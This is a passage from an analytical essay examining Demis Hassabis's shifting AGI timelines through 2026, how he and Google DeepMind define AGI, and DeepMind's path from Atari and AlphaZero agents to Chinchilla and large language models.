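These reasons are the most specific in the record, and they are sensible. Useful agents are evidence about AI's ability to plan and do long tasks, which Hassabis had listed as missing. If engineers work faster, every later step should come sooner. But he did not say how much either had changed his estimate, and a possible arrival in 2029 is only a year earlier than the date he had already given.

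The margin of one year is harder to defend, because 2029 to 2031 is a narrow range for an invention that Hassabis thought might still depend on an undiscovered idea. In the same talk, he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" about what would happen, when there was "huge uncertainty". *The AI Corner*, a newsletter, reports that in another 2026 talk he expected AGI in "around four or five years" and gave 50 percent odds on 2030. If this report is accurate, he didn't mean the margin to cover nearly every possibility, and a date well after 2031 wouldn't have surprised him very much.

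In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The essay argued for a new American body to set standards for the most capable models, and it gave no number. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quoted the phrase on 14 July. The phrase is compatible with both his May forecast and the one he would give in October, so it isn't evidence that he had changed his mind by July.

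The October figure of two to three years is a real revision. Suppose his May range of 2029 to 2031 meant three to five years away. If he hadn't changed his mind, his October range would have been a little over two and a half to a little over four and a half years. Instead, the near end moved seven months earlier, from May 2029 to October 2028, and the far end moved 19 months earlier, from May 2031 to October 2029. Most of the change therefore came from dropping the later years.

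Even so, the new range lies entirely inside the one he gave in January 2025, which ran from January 2028 to January 2030. Judging by those two interviews alone, he seems to have become more precise and hardly changed his mind, but the new dates are much earlier than those he gave at Davos nine months before.

Kanchwala reported that Hassabis's explanation to The Wall Street Journal in October was "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That is reasonable as a description of revisions he had already made. But if he also expected his next revision to bring AGI nearer, he should have made it at once, since a good forecast should already reflect any change the forecaster expects.

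Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, noted that it was unclear which technical progress had persuaded him. Several strong models had appeared since May, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and any of them might have contributed. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) attributed the shorter timeline partly to Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, which had raised $2.1 billion in May and planned its first human trials by the end of the year. But it quoted nothing from Hassabis to connect the two. A large investment and some promising drug candidates are good news for specialised AI in biology, but they are weak evidence of when a general system will exist.

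### The wish to create urgency

At the developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He later told Axios that he used such terms, which he called "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare for more powerful systems. He thought his economist friends still weren't taking AGI seriously enough.

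Hassabis admitted to choosing provocative words but did not say he had chosen a provocative date. A near date would also create urgency, because an economist who hears "2030" has more reason to start work than one who hears "some time in the 2030s". His wish for urgency is therefore a reason to discount his 2026 forecasts a little.

Hassabis's dates don't all fit the idea that he picks them mainly to alarm people. In 2015 he wanted the public debate to begin straight away, but he said human-level AI was many decades off. At Davos, when he was already worried about the risks of a race between companies, he gave a longer range than he had a year earlier.

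### What the reports disagree about

Journalists who covered the October forecast agreed on the new figure but not on the old one. Kanchwala followed The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Hassabis had estimated three to five years earlier in 2026, and added that other outlets had cited longer estimates from Davos and from the India AI Impact Summit in February. 程 wrote that Hassabis had shortened his estimate from 5–10 years to 3–5 years at the beginning of 2026. That date doesn't fit the January interview, in which Hassabis said five to ten.

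Part of the disagreement is about how to describe Hassabis's talk at Stanford. 澎湃新闻 reported that he had forecast three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. The transcript has only the year 2030, with a margin of one year. That is roughly three to five years from the middle of 2026, so the range is a fair conversion, but it already includes the margin that 澎湃新闻 then added again. 澎湃新闻 also placed the talk two months after the April interview, which matches the transcript's publication on 18 June, but Hassabis spoke in May.

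The size of the October revision depends on when Hassabis first said "three to five years." If he said it in January, as 程 reports, his range moved only three months earlier at the near end and 15 months earlier at the far end, and much of the apparent drop to "two to three" would be due to time passing. If he first said it in May, the range moved seven months earlier at the near end and 19 at the far end.

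### Was it always a 20-year mission?

Hassabis also explains his dates more simply, saying that DeepMind began in 2010 as a 20-year project and is on schedule to finish in 2030. He said this on the company's podcast in 2024. When Levy mentioned a 20-year mission in 2025, Hassabis answered that they were "pretty much dead on track". In April 2026 he told Stebbings that he and his colleagues used to extrapolate progress in computing power and algorithms, and had predicted that AGI would take around 20 years. He added that Legg's blog posts were still online for people to check. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* presented this as an assessment that hadn't changed since 2010.

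Legg's posts support part of the story. His two dates, 2025 and 2028, are 15 and 18 years after the company's founding, and "around 20 years" rounds those figures up a little. But Legg was writing about his own prediction, which he first made before the company was founded. The posts are good evidence of what he believed, but they can't show that all three founders had agreed on a schedule or that Hassabis believed in it too.

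The best early evidence of Hassabis's own view is his 2015 lecture. He told the audience that DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use the technology to solve everything else, a two-step mission he still recites. He also called DeepMind an "Apollo programme for artificial intelligence", but in Bell's report he set no deadline for it, as President Kennedy had for the real Apollo programme. He said human-level AI was many decades away, whereas a 20-year schedule from 2010 would have put it 15 years away.

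Two explanations could reconcile the lecture with the mission. Hassabis may have privately expected AGI by about 2030 and given the public a more comfortable figure. Or 20 years may have been a target, which founders can set without expecting to meet it. In that case both statements could have been honest, but he can't use the target as proof that he forecast the date correctly.

His memories of the early years suggest that the 20-year timeline was more a target than a confident forecast. At Stanford he recalled how DeepMind's first game-playing program tried to learn Pong from only the pixels on the screen. For what felt like six months, though he said it may have been two, it couldn't win a single point. The company was running out of money, and he wondered whether they were 10 or even 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon whole games. He told this story as long after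 the event as the one about the 20-year mission, but it deserves somewhat more trust because it makes him look less far-sighted.

Hassabis has used "on track" to cover a wide range of forecasts. When he said it to Levy, who had just worked out that this meant five years to go, he immediately stretched the wait to five to ten years and gave it only "maybe" a 50 percent chance. People would not usually call a project due in five years dead on track with that forecast. At Davos the following January, his longer answer put AGI one to six years after a 2030 deadline. By October, his forecast was one or two years ahead of that deadline.

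Another remark at Stanford makes the schedule look more like a coincidence. Hassabis said he would ideally have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, with the best scientists criticising one another's ideas and testing every step. AGI would then have arrived "maybe 10 years later", he said, and in the meantime the public would have benefited from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said DeepMind had been following this vision of his until chatbots changed the situation.

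Adding those ten years to the forecast Hassabis made in the same talk gives about 2040, thirty years after DeepMind's founding. The ten-year figure was an offhand guess about a hypothetical, so it is weak evidence. But if it is even roughly right, DeepMind's original way of working would have missed the 2030 date by a decade, and the company would be on schedule because of a commercial race that Hassabis says he had worried about for years.

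## What Hassabis and Google DeepMind count as AGI

Hassabis defines the AGI he forecasts as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He told his Google colleague James Manyika in an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), that he had always used this definition. At Davos in January 2026 he stressed its scope, saying "And I mean all", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

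Hassabis chose the brain as his reference point because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and build telescopes and jets. He compares the brain to a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that could run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. A real brain has neither, so it has to specialise to some degree, but it can learn almost anything. He concludes that nobody can be sure a system is fully general until it can do everything brains are known to have done.

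That is a standard for being certain, but a system could be general before anyone was certain. Nearly everyone has general intelligence without ever producing a new theory in physics, which is why Legg set minimal AGI at a lower level. No one person has all the abilities on Hassabis's list, and a system that could do both Einstein's work and Mozart's would surpass every individual who has ever lived. Hassabis would still not call it superintelligent, because he reserves that word for things no human can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of his Davos podcast interview.

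Hassabis insists on consistency and invention. In September 2025 he called it "a nonsense" to describe chatbots as PhD-level intelligences, because they still made elementary mistakes. A general system would perform at PhD level across the board, he said in The Singju Post's transcript *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). In a January 2025 interview, quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he said an AGI should also come up with its own scientific hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones".

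Hassabis's test for AGI is close to Legg's. In July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he suggested testing a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. But he also wanted to see "lighthouse moments", such as a new idea in physics or a game as deep and elegant as Go. He told Manyika that a system would need several of these before it was even a candidate for AGI.

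### The Einstein test

In the best known of these moments, developers would train a system only on what people knew before Einstein's work and see whether it arrived at his theory. Reports differ because Hassabis has changed the details. The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, reported his February 2026 version.

| When | Knowledge ends in | Theory to derive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | No year given | Relativity | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* |
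| July 2025 | 1900 | Special and general relativity | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| September 2025 | 1901 | Special relativity | The Singju Post |
| Early 2026 (published) | 1910 | General relativity | Hassabis and Manyika |
| February 2026 | 1911 | General relativity | The Asia Business Daily |

Kanchwala also gave 1911 and general relativity in October 2026, so that is the best current statement of the test.

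The change matters because these are different problems. Special relativity (1905) explains how measurements of space and time depend on the observer's motion. General relativity (1915) explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. A system whose knowledge ended in 1900 would have to discover both theories. If its knowledge ended in 1911, it could read Einstein's 1905 paper, Hermann Minkowski's 1908 work combining space and time into one geometry, and Einstein's early papers on gravity. It would start with some of the best clues, but Einstein still needed several years to get from there to general relativity.

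Nobody can give this test to a released model, because all of them have been trained on text about relativity. A laboratory would have to train a new model on old text, so the result would be evidence about a training method and only indirectly about any product. The new model might fail because there is far less text from before 1911 than on today's internet, or succeed because later text leaked into its training data, such as a preface from the 1920s in a scanned Victorian textbook. The wording of the task could also spoil the test, because an examiner who asks for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity has already supplied the right question, and Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science.

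More fundamentally, the old texts may not contain enough information for a system to pass the test. The writer Leslie reports the AI researcher Tom Zahavy's argument that many breakthroughs did not make sense given the available data, and that scientists reached them partly because of what they wanted to be true. Kepler had a mystical belief in the centrality of the sun, and Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole. If Zahavy is right, a system that always prefers the explanation best supported by its data could reason perfectly and still fail. Hassabis seems to have something similar in mind when he distinguishes intuitive leaps from incremental advances, and it would make the test harder than a very long logic problem.

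Hassabis has been inconsistent about whether a system that passed the general relativity test would be AGI. In February 2026 he said it would be. In September 2025 he had said only that "perhaps we're nearing an AGI" if a system passed, and he told Manyika he would want several such inventions plus an exhaustive search for weaknesses. The stricter answer fits his definition better, since a machine could find general relativity and still be unable to learn a new job.

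### The company's grid

Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, have published a scale with much lower steps. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). Generality is either narrow or general. Performance has five levels, plus a level zero for things like calculators.

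| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
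| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the best language models were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that the systems of about 2024 were still Emerging AGI on this scale.

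Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" was the best match for many existing definitions, including Legg's, but the match is loose. Their percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its code would be compared with programmers' code. Most adults can't program at all, so "the 50th percentile of skilled adults" is well above what people can typically do. In another respect the grid is easier than Legg's test, because "most tasks" allows some failures. Morris and colleagues would let testers rule a system out by the same kind of search that Legg proposes, but they wrote that the pass mark for a level would "probably not be 100%". They left the exact figure and the list of tasks open.

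Another weakness is that generality has only two values, so a model competent at 60 percent of cognitive tasks and one competent at 95 percent could fall in the same column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

Hassabis's definition would be near the top of the grid. Level 4 requires performance in the top 1 percent, and Einstein was much rarer than that among physicists. A system that equalled the best person in every field would be just short of Level 5. What Hassabis means by AGI can therefore be three levels away from what the term means in one of his company's papers.

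### What the ten faculties leave out

The company's 2026 framework scores a system against a sample of adults on ten mental faculties. It is a good test of the consistency Hassabis demands, because a serious weakness in any one faculty shows up in the profile, however strong the rest are. But it is a poor test of invention, which he also demands, because creativity isn't one of the ten. Burnell and colleagues left it out because people usually call an output creative if it is both new and good, and whether something new is good is a subjective judgement that varies from field to field. The framework instead tests ingredients of creativity, such as world knowledge, problem solving and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. A system could therefore have an excellent profile without anyone having checked for the ability that Hassabis says is "clearly missing".

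Burnell and colleagues also judge a system only by what it achieves, whatever mechanism it uses, and they test it together with its built-in tools. Under their framework, a model that took good notes and consulted them later might do well on memory even though the model itself never changed. Hassabis wants the model itself to keep learning from experience, which researchers call continual learning. He agrees with the complaint that today's AI has a "goldfish brain". It can search the internet and reason about what it finds, but nothing it reads changes the model. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system looks up a historical event online, the test is measuring its ability to search. They also say that a robust system should learn and retain new skills over time, but they don't require any particular way of doing it.

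### One system and three standards

Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on which standard is used. One example is a hypothetical system that combines results real systems had achieved by late 2026. It proves open mathematical conjectures that people give it and solves unfamiliar puzzle games in no more moves than first-time human players. It keeps notes between sessions, but its underlying model doesn't change. It is better at knowledge, language and social understanding than at planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found roughly this pattern in all the systems it covered, though the weaker abilities aren't necessarily below human level.

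A system isn't a minimal AGI if it fails at even one thing that people can typically do. For example, a new warehouse worker learns over a month where things are, which colleague to ask and which shortcuts cause trouble. A system passes this check if its notes let it improve as steadily as she does, but fails if it keeps repeating mistakes it has written down, however good it is at mathematics. I expect a team with two months to search would find some failure of this kind, but that is a guess until a team tries.

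"Competent AGI" is the standard the system is most likely to meet. It could perform at least as well as the average skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, despite a few serious gaps. But Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. The system may pass if examiners accept learning within a session, as in the puzzle games. If they require learning that lasts, the result again depends on the notes.

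The Einstein test can't show whether the system is AGI, because it has already been trained on general relativity. To run the test, the system's developers would have to train a version without that material.

### What the results of 2026 touched

In the interview with Manyika, Hassabis gave the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, as an example of what AI couldn't produce. Researchers working with AI proved it in November 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another famous problem. A committee of outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof but found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind it.

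These results meet the part of the bar that Hassabis had always treated as easier. The harder part was whether AI could *pose* something like the Riemann hypothesis. Humans posed both of these problems, so the proofs don't show that AI can choose which big question to ask. They are very strong evidence that it can reason and keep a long argument straight. They are also some evidence of invention, because proving and conjecturing overlap. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of a different conjecture, about a link between two distant areas of mathematics, that other people had thought of decades earlier. Whoever proves a hard theorem usually has to guess many smaller statements first and see which of them are worth proving.

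Another weakness on Hassabis's list has largely disappeared. He told Manyika that language models couldn't learn a new game, but by December 2026 the best ones could master the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when given a special test setup.

Planning has improved less. The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft worked toward one goal for 27 hours, but Hassabis's example of human planning is someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job later. He says that AI plans on a single time scale, whereas people fit an afternoon's work into a plan for the year. None of these results required continual learning, since a model can prove a theorem that had gone unproven for 167 years and still start its next session unchanged.

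### Whether the bar has moved

A high bar for AGI can explain why Hassabis's date is late, but not necessarily why his forecast stayed at five to ten years while AI improved so quickly. If AGI requires closing five separate gaps, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of closing by 2030, the chance that all five close by then is 33 percent (0.8⁵). The true figure would be higher because the gaps aren't independent, since one advance in learning might also help with memory and planning. The forum post that quotes his January 2025 interview makes a similar point. Its writer guesses that most people would give later dates for AGI if they had to forecast each missing ability separately.

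A demanding definition of AGI makes the predicted wait longer, but the wait should still shrink by a year every year. If a forecaster keeps predicting the same wait, either progress has been slower than they expected or the definition has become more demanding.

Some people suspect that the standard for AGI rises as systems improve. Fridman put a version of this to Hassabis in 2025. He thought that experts would take a system's amazing abilities for granted within weeks and then concentrate on its mistakes, although humans have obvious limits too. Hassabis partly agreed, and said that this was why he would look for "lighthouse moments" as well as flaws. The proposal by Morris and colleagues also allows the test to change, through a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Adding tasks doesn't have to raise the standard, just as a driving examiner can choose a new route every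 day and still test the same skill. But the standard would rise if testers began to pick tasks that only a few people could do.

Hassabis rejected Sam Altman's view that the field had already passed AGI. He said that the term shouldn't become a marketing slogan and that today's systems were nowhere near AGI, however many Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) they solved. He has a commercial reason to deny a competitor's claim to AGI, but he wasn't raising his standard in response to each new success. In January 2025, a year before the Erdős remark and almost two years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he had already said that proving existing conjectures wouldn't be enough. In the same interview, he also demanded consistency and a theory like Einstein's.

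His "always" is harder to confirm for earlier years, since Bell's report of the 2015 lecture gives no threshold.

 

Hassabis has made his standard for AGI stricter in one respect since January 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he added physical intelligence, whereas Morris and colleagues had expressly left physical tasks out of their requirements. The addition can't explain the long forecast he gave that week, because he had already said five to ten years in September 2025, when he listed only cognitive gaps.

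Hassabis now expects AGI sooner than Legg expects full AGI, although Hassabis's definition is at least as demanding. In October 2026 he forecast AGI for 2028 or 2029, while Legg's rough range for full AGI starts in 2031. Hassabis shortened his forecast without loosening his definition, so he must now expect faster progress than he did before.

The parts of the definition that depend on taste are the easiest to change unnoticed, because nobody has a measure of whether a new game is as elegant as Go or whether a conjecture is beautiful enough to count. Hassabis told Manyika that mathematicians would have to agree that a new conjecture was "super meaningful", which at least leaves the decision to people outside his company.

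## From brain-inspired design to large language models

Hassabis uses the brain to define AGI, and in 2010 he also planned to use it as a guide to building AGI. He explained the plan two days before his Singularity Summit talk, in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to discover the algorithms the brain uses, without copying the neurons and synapses that carry them out. Silicon is so unlike brain tissue that the same algorithm might need a completely different implementation. He thought projects to copy the brain's circuits were at least 50 years from producing AGI.

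That remark is the closest Hassabis came to a dated forecast in the year he founded DeepMind. He estimated that the method he rejected would not produce human-level AI until 2060 or later. He presumably expected his own method to be faster, but he didn't say by how much. His remark is consistent with both a 20-year mission and the "many decades" of his 2015 lecture.

He was especially interested in how the brain forms concepts from perception. Machine learning had no good way to go from images to an abstract idea, such as what a city is. At UCL, he and his colleagues were using brain scans and recordings from single cells to learn how people do this. Legg made much the same case for neuroscience in his seminar at the Oxford Martin School.

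Seven years later, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gave the fullest statement of the plan. It started from the premise that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains very few that work. Studying the brain could narrow the search by suggesting new algorithms and validating existing ones. If a method performed poorly, but neuroscientists then found that it was central to how the brain works, engineers would have a reason to persist with it.

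But Hassabis and colleagues called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", because in engineering only results matter. This was sensible, but it makes the plan hard to assess, because successes that resembled the brain could count in its favour and other successes would hardly count against it.

### The Atari agent

DeepMind's first famous program learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) combined a deep neural network with Q-learning, one of the methods Legg had discussed in 2009. The network received the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action, it estimated Q, the total future reward if the agent took that action and then played as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less.

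To train the network, the program compared each estimate with a better-informed one from a moment later:

target = r + γ × (highest Q for the next screen)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the network's estimate for moving the paddle up is 0.50. The agent moves it up and scores nothing, and the network's estimate for the best action on the next screen is 0.80. If γ is 0.99, the target is about 0.79, so training raises the first estimate slightly. Over millions of frames, these updates also raise the estimates for earlier moves that led to a point.

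Training a network on each frame as it arrives tends to work poorly, partly because successive frames are nearly identical. The agent's actions also determine what data it collects next. If it mostly moves left, most of its data will come from the left, which can reinforce a mistake. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the agent's experience from the latest million frames and trained the network on random samples of it, 32 at a time, a technique called experience replay. With the same network design and settings for seven games, their method beat all previous methods on six and an expert human player on three.

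In *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) described a similar process in rats. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire in sequence as the rat runs through a maze, then repeat the sequence while it rests. If experimenters disrupt the repetition, the rat does worse when it returns to the task. According to one theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly and replays them so that the cortex can absorb them slowly. In their longer paper, Hassabis and colleagues called the Atari agent's store of experience "a very primitive hippocampus" and wrote that such theories had directly inspired experience replay.

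The dates complicate this claim. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), a later DeepMind paper, traces the technique to work by Lin in 1992, three years before the earlier of the two papers that Hassabis and colleagues cite for the theory. Mnih and colleagues justified replay as a way to address two practical problems, correlated data and feedback loops. Neuroscience may well have made DeepMind more confident in replay, but it seems to have validated an existing method more than it inspired a new one.

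### Learning and search

The Atari agent mostly reacted to what was on the screen. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledged that agents of this kind need a lot of experience and can't plan as people do, by simulating the future. DeepMind's Go programs added this kind of planning. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

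Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described a loop in which learning and search improve each other:

1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result.
2. A search simulates possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet explored much.
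3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.
4. After the game, training brings the network's estimates closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search made.

AlphaZero started from random play. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. It could search so selectively because its neural network had learned which lines of play were worth examining.

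During AlphaZero's four hours of training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the practice games. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, and AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could work out exactly what position would follow any move. AlphaZero was strong evidence that one learning method could master several games, but weaker evidence that the method would work where the consequences of an action are uncertain, as they are when planning a product launch.

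Legg thought real creativity required searching through possibilities, and that the language models of 2023 mostly blended what people had already written. His example was Move 37, a surprising move AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. He told Patel that the move hadn't come from the human games in AlphaGo's training data. AlphaGo had identified it as unlikely but plausible, then found by searching that it was very good.

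Brain research contributed less to AlphaZero than to the Atari agent. AlphaZero's search came from earlier work on game-playing programs. It resembled the brain in the general idea of looking ahead, which chess programmers had used for decades. People and some animals also imagine outcomes before acting, and Hassabis and colleagues mention jays that hide food according to their future needs.

### The argument that reward is enough

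In 2021 *Reward is enough*, a paper by four DeepMind researchers, proposed a route to AGI that hardly depended on the brain (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). It argued that an agent can't earn the most reward in a rich environment without a wide range of abilities, so a sufficiently good learner would acquire them all in pursuit of a single goal. In its example, an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, the agent might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

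Their main evidence was AlphaZero. Its only reward was for the result of the game, but it discovered openings, learned to play safely when ahead, and balanced attack against defence. TechTalks' critical essay *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its proponents repeated it without specific evidence. That is a little harsh, since AlphaZero is evidence, but board games don't represent well the range of environments where the theory has to hold.

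The bigger difficulty for a forecast is that Silver and colleagues' hypothesis could be true even if AGI is centuries away. They offered no guarantee about how much experience their agents would need. They noted that natural selection could itself count as a reward-maximising process, and it took hundreds of millions of years to produce human intelligence.

They also doubted that the main alternative, large language models, would be enough. OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, the year before. Silver and colleagues accepted that predicting text had been very successful, but thought it might not produce language in its full richness. They also thought that learning from recorded data might only solve problems that the data already largely solved. For example, no one could learn how to build a nut harvester from even a huge record of squirrels gathering nuts.

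### How language models overtook the plan

GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, a month before the paper by Hassabis and colleagues appeared. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant the earlier words, or pieces of words, are to each new one and draws more information from the more relevant ones. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a transformer processing the word "it" should draw mainly on "trophy".

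Supporters of the brain-inspired plan can claim some credit for large language models. Hassabis and colleagues described attention as one of the ideas AI had taken from neuroscience, and mentioned its recent success in machine translation. But a basic language model only learns to predict the next token, without goals or rewards from an environment.

Learning from text also avoids the problem Hassabis set himself in 2010, which was to get a machine from images of buildings to the concept of a city. People who write about cities already have that concept, so a model can learn a good deal about cities from millions of sentences without having seen a city.

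OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that language models improved predictably as they grew. They advised developers with ten times as much computing power to make a model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, showed that this advice was wrong. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computing power.

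One of their three methods fitted a formula to the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other. In the models of the time, the third term was far too large.

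| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by building Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data. It outperformed all three larger models on a wide range of tests. On the MMLU exam it averaged 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

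OpenAI's researchers had gone wrong partly because they trained every model on the same schedule, which slowed learning towards the end of a run of fixed length. They judged shorter training by results from the middle of long runs, which made it look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. Many of their models were also very small.

The ratio of 20 became a rule of thumb, but it minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train many models on far more data than that ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has users.

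In 2020, GPT-3 met, for language alone, the expectation Legg recalled that models of the 2020s would learn from more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 80 years would take in about 880 million words. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's training data equalled about 250 such lifetimes, and Chinchilla's about 1,200. The comparison overstates the models' lead because it leaves out everything else a person sees and touches.

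### Why DeepMind changed course

Hassabis presents the change as ordinary scientific practice. In TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of an interview, he says he had no fixed view about which approach would work. DeepMind was running several at once, including Chinchilla, a chatbot called Sparrow, reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaZero, and designs based on neuroscience. When scaling began to show results, DeepMind shifted resources to it.

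Chinchilla shows that DeepMind was doing serious work on scaling eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The summary places the change in 2017 and 2018, but that can't be right for Chinchilla or Sparrow, which both date from 2022. A review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis on tianpan.co (2026) also says he understood the importance of transformers later than he should have. Pursuing several approaches at once makes a lab less likely to miss the right one, but it doesn't ensure that the best one gets enough money early.

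Commercial pressure also contributed to the shift toward language models. Hassabis said in AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond* that he and his colleagues had expected these models to be useful mainly to scientists and other specialists. The public's willingness to use unreliable chatbots surprised them and changed Google's outlook. That led to DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, which pooled engineers and computing power. Hassabis described the Gemini models as a result of the merger. DeepMind had worked for years without having to contribute to Google's profits, but by January 2026 it was central to Google's products, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

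DeepMind kept one part of its old plan by designing Gemini from the beginning to handle images and video as well as text. According to a January 2025 Semafor report, the company was betting that text alone would not be the faster way to AGI, and that training on several kinds of data would lead to reasoning. DeepMind accepted that this approach would mean a slower start.

### What survived of the old ideas

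Legg sees language models as a step towards a theory he has known since his doctorate. AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfectly intelligent agent, has two parts. The first is an ideal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here x is the data, the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The probability that a symbol s comes next is M(xs)/M(x), the share of these programs' total weight that belongs to those that print s next. AIXI's second part, search, uses a version of the predictor to forecast the observations and rewards that would follow from every possible course of action, then takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, because none can calculate M exactly.

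Legg told Patel that going from an excellent sequence predictor to a powerful general agent would be "just sort of another step", in which developers would add search and a reward signal. He regarded the large models of 2023 as excellent predictors, so he thought much of the problem was already solved.

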